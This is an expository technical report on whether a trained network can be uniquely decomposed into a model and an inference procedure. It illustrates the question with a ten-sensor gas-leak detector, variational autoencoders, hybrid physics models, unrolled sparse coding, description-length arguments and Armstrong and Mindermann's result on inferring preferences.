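# Tests for Telling a Network's Model from Its Inference Procedure

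## What it means to split a network into a model and an inference procedure

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, whose connection strengths (the weights) are learned from examples. Once trained, it behaves as a fixed function from inputs to answers. People who study networks often describe them as if they had two parts. In this report, "network" means the whole trained system, and "model" means only the part that represents how things are, such as the rules of a game or the probability of a disease. The inference procedure is the part that uses the model to turn an input into an answer. A model and an inference procedure that together reproduce the network's behaviour form a decomposition of it.

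The model and the inference procedure can differ greatly in size. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* observes that the rules of Go are few and simple, yet good play needs a very large neural network. It also says that in current large language models the world model and the inference machine are "one and the same". Bengio et al. (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building the two separately: a world model that assigns probabilities to theories, and an inference machine that uses those probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is. An engineer who builds a system this way knows where the boundary is. Nobody designed such a boundary into an ordinary trained network, and one can draw it in many places and still reproduce all of the network's answers.

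### The condition, and two pairs that always meet it

Write $X$ for the set of possible inputs and $f$ for the function the network computes. A pair $(m, i)$ of a model and an inference procedure fits the network when

$$i(m, x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \in X.$$

Here $m$ is anything one can write down (a table, a list of probabilities, a set of rules), and $i$ is any procedure that takes $m$ and an input and returns an answer. The condition is very easy to meet because it restricts only the answers, not what happens between input and answer.

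Any network can be split exactly into a model $m$ and an inference procedure $i$ in two ways that require no insight. The first puts everything into $m$, which lists each input with the network's answer, and $i$ finds the right row. If there are too many inputs to list, $m$ can be the network's complete program and $i$ the instruction "run $m$ on $x$". The second leaves $m$ empty and makes $i$ the network's entire calculation. There are many splits in between, because one can move a single fact from $m$ into the code of $i$ without changing an answer.

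Current disagreements are about less extreme versions. A stored-answer decomposition has a rich model and a trivial procedure, and a lookup table is its extreme case. A worked-out-answer decomposition has a compact model and a procedure that does substantial computation for each input. Amortised inference blurs the two because it replaces a fresh calculation for each input with a learned mapping from inputs directly to approximate answers. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, describe one way to learn this mapping, which is to run the slow calculation on many inputs and train a network on the pairs of inputs and answers.

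Looking inside a network is of limited help unless the observer first limits what counts as finding a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, cut the network's computation in two, $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, and ask whether the activations at the cut contain a simplified picture of the world. They want to exclude lookup tables, such as a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a table of move sequences, which they think it unhelpful to call a model of the game. But if any function may be used to read the picture off the activations, then every network contains a "world model", because the observer can define the picture as whatever the function returns. So they allow only simple functions, such as linear ones, chosen in advance. They also call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read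 it off the raw input.

### A detector with ten sensors

An example small enough to check by hand shows the whole difficulty. A building may or may not have a gas leak. Each of ten sensors either fires or stays silent, independently of the others given whether there is a leak. The network takes the ten readings and returns the probability of a leak.

There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of readings, so one description is a table of 1,024 answers, one per pattern, and a procedure that looks up the row for a given pattern.

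A second description specifies how leaks and sensors behave. It needs the probability $\pi$ of a leak before any reading, and for each sensor $j$ the probability $p_j$ that it fires if there is a leak and $q_j$ that it fires if there is none. That makes $1 + 10 + 10 = 21$ numbers, or $2n + 1$ for $n$ sensors. *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses the same count. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes model. They call it generative because it can generate readings by first drawing whether there is a leak and then drawing each sensor's reading. The inference procedure is Bayes' rule, which computes the probability of a leak from the readings.

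A third description comes from doing the algebra of Bayes' rule once and keeping the result. Griffiths and colleagues give the steps. Write $x_j = 1$ if sensor $j$ fires and $0$ if it does not. Because the sensors are independent given the cause, the odds of a leak are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio per sensor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$L(x) = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{j=1}^{10}\left[x_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j} + (1-x_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-q_j}\right].$$

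Collect everything that multiplies $x_j$ into a weight $w_j$, and everything left over into a constant $w_0$:

$$w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - \log\frac{1-p_j}{1-q_j}, \qquad w_0 = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{j=1}^{10}\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-q_j}.$$

Then $L(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and the probability of a leak is $1/(1 + e^{-L(x)})$. This is a weighted sum of 11 numbers passed through a squashing function, which is what a neural network with no hidden layers computes. Statisticians call this logistic regression.

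So the table, the generative model with Bayes' rule, and the weighted sum agree on all 1,024 patterns. (By the "learned" condition of Li and colleagues, with linear reading functions, the detector's log-odds would not count as a learned world model, since they are already a linear function of the raw readings. That seems right for so small a device, but it does mean their criterion cannot choose between the three descriptions.)

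The step from 21 numbers to 11 loses information. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) prove in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* that for any weighted sum of this kind and any choice of the ten probabilities $p_j$ between 0 and 1, exactly one naive Bayes model with those probabilities gives the same answers. This is because $w_j$ and $p_j$ together fix $q_j$, and then $w_0$ fixes $\pi$. Ten numbers stay free, so infinitely many generative models fit.

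They can also be very different models. The two settings below use ten identical sensors. The first seven rows describe the same detector in the same building, but something has changed in the last two.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak before any reading | 50% | 99.1% |
| A sensor fires if there is a leak | 80% | 90% |
| A sensor fires if there is none | 20% | 36% |
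| Weight of each sensor, $w_j$ | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Constant, $w_0$ | −13.86 | −13.86 |
| Answer when five of the ten fire | 50% | 50% |
| How often a given sensor fires | 50% | 89.5% |
| Answer from one silent sensor, the other nine missing | 20% | 94.5% |
| Answer when five fire, after leaks drop to 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

The building is as likely to leak as not in one setting and almost always leaks in the other, but no pattern of ten readings can distinguish the two settings.

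Training that rewards only the answers does not help. *On Discriminative Bayesian Network Classifiers and Logistic Regression* (Roos, Wettig and colleagues, 2005) starts from the known result that a naive Bayes model trained to predict the cause, with no reward for predicting the readings, is equivalent to logistic regression. Someone who wrote out all 21 numbers and trained them this way would still get evidence about only 11 combinations of them.

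If the detector gives a yes-or-no alarm and no probability, even more models fit its behavior. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a network for three pregnancy tests that returns "yes" when the probability of pregnancy reaches 0.9. The network's prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87, but they calculate that any prior from 0.684 to just below 0.970 would give the same verdict on every set of test results.

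Chan and Darwiche also show how to turn such a classifier into a decision diagram, a chart that one follows from question to question until it ends in yes or no. For ten binary sensors, their general bound limits the diagram to 99 nodes. The diagram is a fourth description of a ten-sensor alarm and, like the table, it stores the answers. Its model is about a tenth the size of the table, and its procedure is nearly as trivial as a table lookup.

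### Comparing a network with a Bayes net, or with inference on one

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with arrows for their dependencies, plus the probabilities that go with the arrows. The generative model of the leak is one. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that Bayes nets are no easier to understand than neural networks. A Bayes net with nodes called "rain" and "sprinkler" looks clear, but the mathematics doesn't use the names. If they were replaced with random strings, the reader would have to work out what each node stands for, just as with a neuron.

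One commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* objected that finding a network to be carrying out some algorithm for Bayesian inference on a big Bayes net would be enormous progress, even if the Bayes net itself were still unreadable. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly, the commenter argued, starts with that step done. The reply partly accepted this but distinguished comparing a network with a Bayes net from comparing it with inference on a Bayes net. In the first comparison, the two have basically the same structure: "both are circuits".

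The leak detector's Bayes net has ten arrows going from one node to the sensors, while its weighted sum has ten arrows going from ten nodes to the answer. The drawings differ only in the direction of the arrows, so the reply that "both are circuits" is correct about structure. But the nodes and arrows mean different things. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the nodes in a probabilistic graphical model are random variables and the edges are dependencies, while the nodes in a neural network are units of computation and the edges give the order of execution. Following the arrows of the Bayes net produces simulated sensor readings, not a verdict about a leak. In the notation above, the reply compares $f$ with $m$ and leaves out $i$. The like-for-like comparison is between $f$ and $i$ applied to $m$.

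The discovery the commenter imagines would also reveal less than it seems to. The 11-number detector does contain an algorithm for Bayesian inference, made up of ten additions and a squashing function. But that algorithm counts equally as inference on setting A and on setting B, so analysts who found it would still not know which Bayes net it is running on. Someone who starts from a Bayes net and writes the inference code already knows which net it is, and that is a real advantage of building systems that way.

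### Why the choice matters

If every decomposition gives the same answers, one might shrug and use whichever is convenient. The trouble starts when something changes.

The bottom rows of the table show the simplest cases. If nine sensors fail and the tenth stays silent, the chance of a leak is 20% under setting A and 94.5% under setting B. If repairs reduce leaks to a known rate of 10%, the two settings' answers for the same five firing sensors now differ by a factor of a hundred. The table of 1,024 answers has no row for a missing reading, and the weighted sum doesn't provide for one either, though a physical device would still do something. If a dead sensor sends the same signal as a silent one, the detector in the first case would report a leak probability of about one in a million, which matches neither setting.

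That doesn't really rule out both generative models. A defender can say that the procedure had no information that the sensors were dead, and made a correct inference from ten that appeared silent. This is an example of mimicry, a common move in which one decomposition reproduces the evidence that people thought was distinctive of another.

Khosravi and colleagues have a way to choose between settings like A and B. They record which patterns of readings actually occur and, among the generative models that agree with the classifier, take the one that makes the record most likely. A log of sensor firings would separate A from B within days, but it would do so by adding facts about the building. The detector would be unchanged, and nothing in it was a reason to prefer A or B before the log was collected.

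Changing the inference budget, meaning the steps, layers, tokens or search nodes allowed for one answer, affects Bayes' rule and a table lookup differently. If we stop applying Bayes' rule after four sensors, we still have a rough answer based on those four. If we stop a table lookup partway, we have no answer, and giving a finished lookup more time doesn't improve the result. Someone deciding whether to pay for more computation needs to know which of these the network resembles.

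The split also matters for deciding what to repair. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study agents that plan with a learned world model and ask whether the planning rule or the world model is at fault when a plan goes badly. They attribute to the rule whatever loss would remain if the agent kept the same rule but had a perfect world model, and they attribute the rest to the world model. They prove that this split cannot, in general, be recovered by watching the agent. For a loss of size $c$, they construct a family of two-step worlds in which the agent's recorded behaviour is identical but the rule's share of the loss ranges from none to all of it. Any estimate of that share must be off by at least $c/2$ on average in some of those worlds, however many episodes one watches.

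In this preprint, Zhu and colleagues give the observer both the planning rule and the world model, but not how the real world would have responded to actions the agent never tried. This ambiguity differs from the detector's, but passive observation fails to resolve it even with the two parts labelled, which is a reason to doubt that more passive observation would resolve the detector's. The preprint's remedy is to intervene by testing the untried actions.

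### Proposed evidence, and three tests for it

Researchers have proposed several signatures as evidence for preferring one decomposition to another. A signature is an observable or computable property that is supposed to occur with one kind of description and not its rival.

- Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed language, and the proposal is to prefer the shorter pair, although there is a proof that extreme pairs come out among the simplest.
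- Computing cost adds a charge for running the procedure, so that a description cannot win by being short and absurdly slow.
- Growth of computation with difficulty should mark a network that works its answers out, because a lookup takes as long for a hard question as for an easy one.
- Response to a changed inference budget should be strong if extra steps do real work, and weak if the answer was already in store.
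- Transfer and distribution shift (a difference between the inputs or environment in training and those in use) should show whether one changed fact carries through to every answer that depends on it or leaves old answers in place.
- Modularity is the presence of separable pieces inside the network, such that one can damage or replace the piece that holds the model while the procedure goes on working.

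Any of these might give a useful hint, but it is harder to tell whether any gives a principled answer. An answer is principled if facts about the network determine the choice of decomposition, and conventional if the choice rests on a stipulation that could reasonably have been different. Philosophers dispute whether principled answers exist, but we can still say what would qualify as one.

A ranking of descriptions by length would have to survive a change of description language. The leak detector takes 1,024 numbers to describe as a table, 21 as a generative model and 11 as a weighted sum. If the sensors are identical and the language has a way to say "the same for all ten", those counts fall to 11, 3 and 2, because only the number of firing sensors matters. The order stays the same in this case, but it would change in a language with a single symbol for this particular table. Most people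 would call that language rigged, but they would then need to explain what makes a language fair without already assuming the answer.

It would also have to exclude the rival, not just rank it lower. That 11 numbers are fewer than 1,024 is a reason to write the detector down as a weighted sum, but it is no evidence that the box on the wall lacks a memory chip with 1,024 entries. Finding that the box has room for only 200 stored numbers would be evidence, because the plain table would not fit. That finding would not rule out the 99-node diagram, so the strength of an exclusion depends on which rivals someone has thought to check.

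It would also have to select one decomposition rather than a family. The generative reading of the detector fails here because it leaves ten numbers free. This problem is general. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) starts from an older result that recovering the true hidden variables behind a set of data is generally impossible without further assumptions. Some ambiguity is harmless, though. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions, for worlds with linear dynamics, under which a learned representation must match the true hidden state up to an orthogonal transformation, roughly a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. Two models that differ by a rotation, with the rest of the description rotated to suit, predict the same thing after every action, so there is little point in counting them as rivals. Settings A and B, however, disagree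 as soon as a sensor fails. The sensible reading of this test is therefore that the surviving decompositions must agree about the effects of every change one could make to the world, the budget or the parts of the network.

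## Systems built with separate parts, and what training does to them

It makes sense to try these signatures first on systems built with two separate parts, because their designers know the answer. A signature that fails on those systems deserves little trust on a network that nobody designed that way.

### Software that keeps the two apart

Probabilistic programming is the clearest case. The programmer writes the model as a short program with random quantities, and separate software, the inference engine, works out what the data imply about them. Microsoft's Infer.NET is one such tool. Guiver (2010), in *The separation of model and inference*, gives the Infer.NET team's four reasons for the design: readers can see the assumptions because no inference code surrounds them, one model can answer several different questions, users can run different algorithms on the same model, and changing an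 assumption means editing only the model.

Guiver's example is a cyclist's ride to work. Five rides took 15, 17, 16, 19 and 13 minutes, and the model assumes that ride times vary by an unknown amount around an unknown average. He runs three standard algorithms on the same model. All three give an average of about 16 minutes, but their estimates of how much tomorrow's ride could vary differ. The chance that it takes 20 minutes or more is 1.09% with expectation propagation, 0.85% with Gibbs sampling and 0.01% with variational message passing. Guiver notes that Gibbs sampling should be exact given enough iterations, so the 0.01% is probably too low by a factor of roughly a hundred.

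Anyone who has the source code can tell that the procedure is at fault, since all three runs share a model. The answers alone aren't enough to establish this, because an exact procedure would also give about 0.01% if it worked from a model in which rides vary less from day to day. So even in this textbook case, the evidence for the split comes from reading the code or swapping one of the parts (as one can switch off the search in some chess programs).

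Infer.NET offers a fixed set of inference algorithms. In *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Inference*, Mansinghka, Schaechtle and colleagues add language constructs that let users program the inference as well as the model, so they don't have to rely on hard-coded algorithms.

*On Model Mismatch and Bayesian Analysis* (2016), a blog post from the same period as these languages, relates a complaint from that year's NIPS, a large machine learning conference, that separating the model from inference is nice in principle, but in practice people choose the model partly because it allows fast inference. The post accepts that this happens but still defends separation, because analysts should criticise a model after running inference on it, revise it, and repeat, and this loop only makes sense if the model and the inference remain distinct steps.

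The complaint seems right about how people work, but it is a weaker argument against the split than it sounds. A cyclist who picks a bell-shaped distribution because it makes the calculation easy still has a model in one file and an inference engine in another. The harder cases are those where training, rather than a person, fits the two parts to each other, as in the variational autoencoder, which the post mentions.

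### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder has two parts, a decoder and an encoder, which the designer trains together. For example, one for handwritten digits could summarise each 784-pixel image $x$ by 50 hidden numbers, $z$.

The decoder is part of the model. To generate an image, one draws $z$ from a fixed simple distribution $p(z)$, and the decoder turns $z$ into a probability for each pixel, $p(x \mid z)$.

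Inference runs the other way, from an image to the hidden numbers that probably produced it. The exact answer is the posterior distribution $p(z \mid x)$. Calculating it with Bayes' rule requires an integral over every possible setting of the 50 numbers, which takes too much computation.

The encoder supplies an approximate posterior $q(z \mid x)$ instead. It takes the image and returns, in a single pass, a mean and a variance for each of the 50 numbers, which together define $q$. This is called amortised inference, and it replaces the older practice of fitting a new $q$ to every image.

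Ideally, training would make the real images as probable as possible under the model, but $\log p(x)$ requires the same impossible integral. Training therefore raises a lower bound on it, which also has a reading as a code length:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree.

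The decoder's weights affect both terms on the right. Training can therefore raise the bound either by making the data more probable or by changing the model so that the encoder can match its exact posterior. The second way makes the model better suited to its inference procedure but a somewhat worse fit to the data.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap and divided it into two parts by source. For each image, they searched for the best $q$ of the permitted shape, here a bell curve in which the 50 numbers vary independently. The approximation gap is the distance that remains between this best $q$ and the exact posterior. The amortisation gap is the further loss from using the encoder's one-pass answer instead of the best $q$. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified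 version of the CIFAR-10 colour photographs. The gaps are measured in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Total gap | Share from amortisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 48% |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 58% |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | 72% |

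The photograph figures come from only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for each of the other sets, because fitting a separate $q$ to every image is slow. A larger encoder narrowed the amortisation gap on the two easier sets. But Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2018) point out in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* that an encoder whose layout wrongly treats some hidden variables as independent cannot represent the exact posterior, even with unlimited capacity.

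In one respect the designed split survives training very well, since the encoder and decoder have separate weights and an experimenter can replace one without changing the other. Cremer and colleagues took a trained autoencoder for digits, discarded the encoder, froze the decoder and trained a new encoder with no hidden layers. The total gap was 45 nats, of which 43 came from amortisation. The test correctly showed that the model was as good as before and that the new inference procedure was very poor.

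Cremer and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the digits, with an encoder that could produce more complicated distributions than a bell curve. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average log-probabilities of −89.80 and −88.94 nats per image. They then measured how well the best possible bell curve matches each model's exact posterior. The mismatch was 1.43 nats for the model trained with a bell-curve encoder and 24.6 nats for the other. Both models were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from the encoder each decoder was trained with.

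The size of the effect depends on details unrelated to digits. When Cremer and colleagues dropped a warm-up schedule from early training, the 24.6 fell to 2.7. The effect also depends on how freely the decoder can adapt. The approximation gap was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder and 1.63 with four. An analyst who examines such a decoder to learn how the network models digits is also looking at effects of the encoder and the training schedule.

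Opinions differ on whether this is a defect. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) treats a large amortisation gap as a concern because it takes training further from the goal of making the data probable. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) instead proposes deliberately restricting the encoder, arguing that this can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting the training images.

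### When the wrong model is the better one

A much older result supports the more relaxed view. *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) studies Markov random fields, which are probability models of many variables, such as the pixels of an image, where only neighbours are directly tied. The task is to estimate the strengths of the ties from samples, then use the fitted model to clean up a new, noisy sample.

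Doing either step exactly generally requires a sum over every possible configuration. For a black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten, that is $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$. Wainwright assumes that this is too much to compute and replaces the sum in both steps with the same approximation, which takes less computation. The estimation step then chooses the parameters for which the approximate procedure reproduces the frequencies found in the data. These generally aren't the true parameters, because the approximate procedure would usually get the frequencies wrong if it started from the true ones. Even an infinite amount of data would therefore lead to the "wrong" model.

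Wainwright proves that this is an advantage here, because the model's errors can partly cancel the errors of the approximate prediction step. Statisticians normally consider it a serious fault in an estimator.

The leak detector gives a simpler illustration of the cancelling, though not of his theorem. Suppose two sensors share a wire and always fire together, with the probabilities of setting A (80% with a leak, 20% without, and leaks as likely as not). When both fire, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the chance of a leak is 80%. A procedure that treats the sensors as independent counts that evidence twice, gets odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and returns 94%. If the model's 80% and 20% are replaced with false values of two thirds and one third, each sensor contributes odds of 2 to 1, and the same procedure gets 4 to 1, which is the correct 80%. The answer is also correct when both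 sensors are silent.

If an engineer later repairs the procedure so that it counts the pair once, the false model gives 67% and the true one gives 80%. The repair improves the procedure but makes the false model's answers worse. Which model is best therefore depends on which procedure will use it.

This means that looking for the most accurate description of the world that fits inside a network can fail to find the network's model. Training rewards good answers, and a limited procedure may produce them by using a model whose errors offset its own. An analyst who assumed the detector's procedure was exact would also get its model wrong, because the double-counting procedure with false numbers gives the same answers for this pair of sensors as a careful procedure with true ones. Telling them apart requires changing the wiring or the procedure.

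### A physical part and a flexible part

In the autoencoder, the designer at least knows which weights belong to the model. Hybrid generative models raise a related problem inside the model. They combine known physics with a neural component meant to supply what the physics leaves out. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) examines when training recovers both parts correctly.

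One of their examples is a pendulum with friction and an outside push. Its angle $\varphi$ obeys

$$\ddot{\varphi} + \omega^2 \sin\varphi + \xi\dot{\varphi} - A\cos(2\pi\nu t) = 0.$$

The designer knows the first two terms, which describe an ideal pendulum, but not the value of $\omega$. A neural component $g$ has to learn the friction and the push. Replacing $\omega$ with any other value $\omega'$ and adding $(\omega^2 - \omega'^2)\sin\varphi$ to $g$ leaves the total unchanged, and therefore the motion too. With $\omega' = 0$, the neural component models the entire effect of gravity, which the physics component was meant to model.

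A neural component flexible enough to represent that extra term can therefore take over from the physical one without fitting the data any worse. Ye and colleagues warn of this and cite earlier systems whose designers limited the neural component to prevent it. Such a limit is sensible, but designers have to choose it themselves, because the recorded motion alone doesn't determine how the work should be divided between the two parts.

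In their experiments, two earlier methods that limit the neural component recovered the physical parameters reasonably well but got the neural component wrong, which is a little different from a takeover. On a scale where 1 means that the hidden quantities match the true friction and push up to a linear transformation, the earlier methods scored 0.59 and 0.79, and their new method scored 0.99.

The fit alone would not have revealed this. The earlier methods reproduced the observed swings with mean squared errors of 0.027 and 0.052, against 0.029 for the new method. Ye and colleagues then had each system use its inferred quantities to predict the same pendulum's motion from a different starting position. The errors rose to 1.74 and 2.37 for the earlier methods, roughly 65 and 46 times as large, but only to 0.069 for the new one. This suggests that tests that change something can detect failures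 missed by tests that look only at how well a system accounts for what it has already seen.

The new method gets its advantage from extra information about which training recordings come from the same pendulum. The theory requires groups of recordings from at least seven different pendulum settings. In the experiment, the score passed 0.85 at seven settings and levelled off from eight. Ye and colleagues say the method doesn't apply when nobody knows which recordings belong together or can guess it from their order in time.

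### A solver that becomes a network

In the last case, the model and the inference procedure start out completely separate but do not stay that way. Sparse coding describes an image patch $x$ as a sum of a few pieces from a dictionary $D$, a matrix with one piece in each column. The dictionary is the model. The inference procedure looks for a list $z$ of the amounts of each piece, mostly zeros, that makes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ small. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many pieces.

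A standard solver starts from $z = 0$ and repeats one step:

$$z \leftarrow h(Wx + Sz), \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{c}D^{\top}, \qquad S = I - \tfrac{1}{c}D^{\top}D.$$

Here $c$ is a constant that keeps the steps small enough, and $h$ moves every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. After many repetitions, $z$ converges to the answer. Each repetition computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple nonlinear function, as a layer of a neural network does. Three repetitions therefore make a three-layer network, and at this stage one can read the dictionary from its weights, since $D = cW^{\top}$.

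In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed training the unrolled solver. Three steps are too few to reach the right answer, so training adjusts $W$, $S$ and the thresholds in $h$ to bring the output after three steps as close to it as possible. Training isn't constrained to preserve the formulas that tied $W$ and $S$ to a dictionary. For patches of 100 pixels and a dictionary of 400 pieces, the 40,000 numbers in $D$ used to determine everything else. Training can now vary the 40,000 entries of $W$ and the 160,000 entries of $S$ independently. The old formula for $W$ can still be used to recover a matrix from it, but in general that matrix isn't the dictionary that $S$ would imply, and there may be no dictionary that fits $S$.

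A defender of the original split could collect many patches with the network's outputs for them, then find the matrix that best rebuilds the patches from the outputs. If the trained network is accurate, this would probably give a matrix close to the original $D$. But it would work only because the defender already knows that the outputs are amounts of dictionary pieces, so the method assumes the decomposition it was supposed to find.

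A second engineer who has never heard of sparse coding could start with random weights in the same three layers, train on the same examples and happen to end up with the same trained weights as the first engineer. The two networks would be identical, even though only the first engineer's began as a solver with a dictionary, so any signature that depends only on the network must give the same result for both. The first engineer designed the network with separate parts, but training has erased that split from the weights.

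## Simplicity measured by description length

Two identical networks have the same shortest description, however their engineers produced the weights. Description length therefore meets the minimal requirement that a signature give the same result for identical networks. Preferring the shorter decomposition is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than an explanation needs.

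### Counting bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The other comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. No program can find the shortest program for every string, so in practice people count bits in a more limited language.

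The minimum description length principle is the practical version. It tells an analyst to choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to state the data with its help. Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can copy out the table. One can also state the coefficients of the polynomial that expresses Newton's law, then the heights, then the small deviations of the recorded times from the predicted ones, which takes far fewer bits.

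For a network, the data are its own answers. Every decomposition reproduces them exactly, so there are no deviations to record, and the description lengths differ only in the length of the model plus the length of the procedure.

### The ten-sensor detector in bits

Suppose we write every number in the gas-leak detector with 8 bits and ignore rounding errors.

| Description | Numbers | Bits, before the procedure |
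|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Generative model, used with Bayes' rule | 21 | 168 |
| Weighted sum | 11 | 88 |

The table is 8,024 bits longer than the generative model. At 8 bits a character, the difference is about 1,000 characters of code, far more than Bayes' rule needs. In any ordinary programming language, the generative model plus code for Bayes' rule is therefore a shorter description of this detector than the table.

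The table takes 8,192 bits uncompressed, but a short program can reproduce it by computing the weighted sum for each of the 1,024 patterns and printing the answers. That program contains the 11 numbers, the formula and a loop, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly more than the description length of the weighted sum. The shortest descriptions of a device with a printed table and a device with a formula therefore differ by about the length of the loop, even though the devices work very differently.

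The gap between 168 and 88 bits is exactly the number of bits needed to write the ten numbers that the detector's answers leave free. A defender of the generative model can avoid writing most of those bits by adopting a rule such as "every sensor fires half the time when there is a leak". For the detector that fits settings A and B, exactly one generative model obeys this rule. In that model, sensors fire 6% of the time when there is no leak, and the probability of a leak before any reading is about 1 in 1,900, far lower than in setting A or B. A preference for short descriptions therefore picks out a specific building here, but only because one half takes few bits to write.

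Grünwald defends the preference for shorter hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He doesn't claim that shorter hypotheses are more likely to be true. His defence works well for someone who must predict new data from a small sample, but less well for someone who already has all the network's answers and wants to know how the network produces them.

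### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

An argument about human preferences generalizes the detector's difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The observer knows the person's complete policy $\pi$, which gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair $(p, R)$ fits when $p(R) = \pi$. This has the same form as the condition $i(m, x) = f(x)$, with the reward in place of the model and the planner in place of the inference procedure.

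Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three of the fitting pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The indifferent planner ignores its input and returns $\pi$. Its partner is a reward of zero for everything, so the person wants nothing.
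- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, so the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Its partner is the greedy planner's reward with the sign reversed, so the person always does what they least want.

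One might expect a preference for simplicity to remove such oddities. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, by starting from the shortest fitting pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward gives $\pi$. Wrapping $\pi$ in an instruction to ignore all input gives the indifferent planner, and adding a zero reward completes the pair. Each step takes only a few lines of code in an ordinary language $L$, so

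$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c,$$

where $(p, R)$ is the shortest fitting pair, $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is a limit on how many bits these constructions can add in that language. Similar steps lead to the other two pairs. All three are therefore within $c$ bits of the minimum.

We can reverse the signs in any pair, including the one we would consider correct. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$, and its length differs by at most $c$. For example, someone who likes chocolate and usually gets it becomes someone who hates chocolate and usually fails to avoid it. Simplicity hardly distinguishes the two descriptions, although a helpful assistant would need to know which was right.

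The last part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case is a conjecture that the pair a sensible person would endorse is a good deal longer than the minimum. Such a pair has to describe human biases in quantitative detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that there is no simple way to get this information from the policy, because judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even within one person. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer complained that an earlier version did not justify this assumption, and that $c$ might be large enough to make "among the simplest" a weak claim. The reply satisfied the reviewer about the assumption, but the size of $c$ remained a matter of judgement, because Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable when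 its $c$ seems intuitively low enough.

In Appendix A, they consider measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to length. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so its pair stays near the minimum. The greedy planner seems slower, because it must run the policy once for each available action to find the one that earns the 1. They avoid these repeated runs with a planner that reads the reward's source code, finds the policy in it and runs it once, but this adds the assumption that planners can read code. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be comparably complex, which rules out the three pairs above but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

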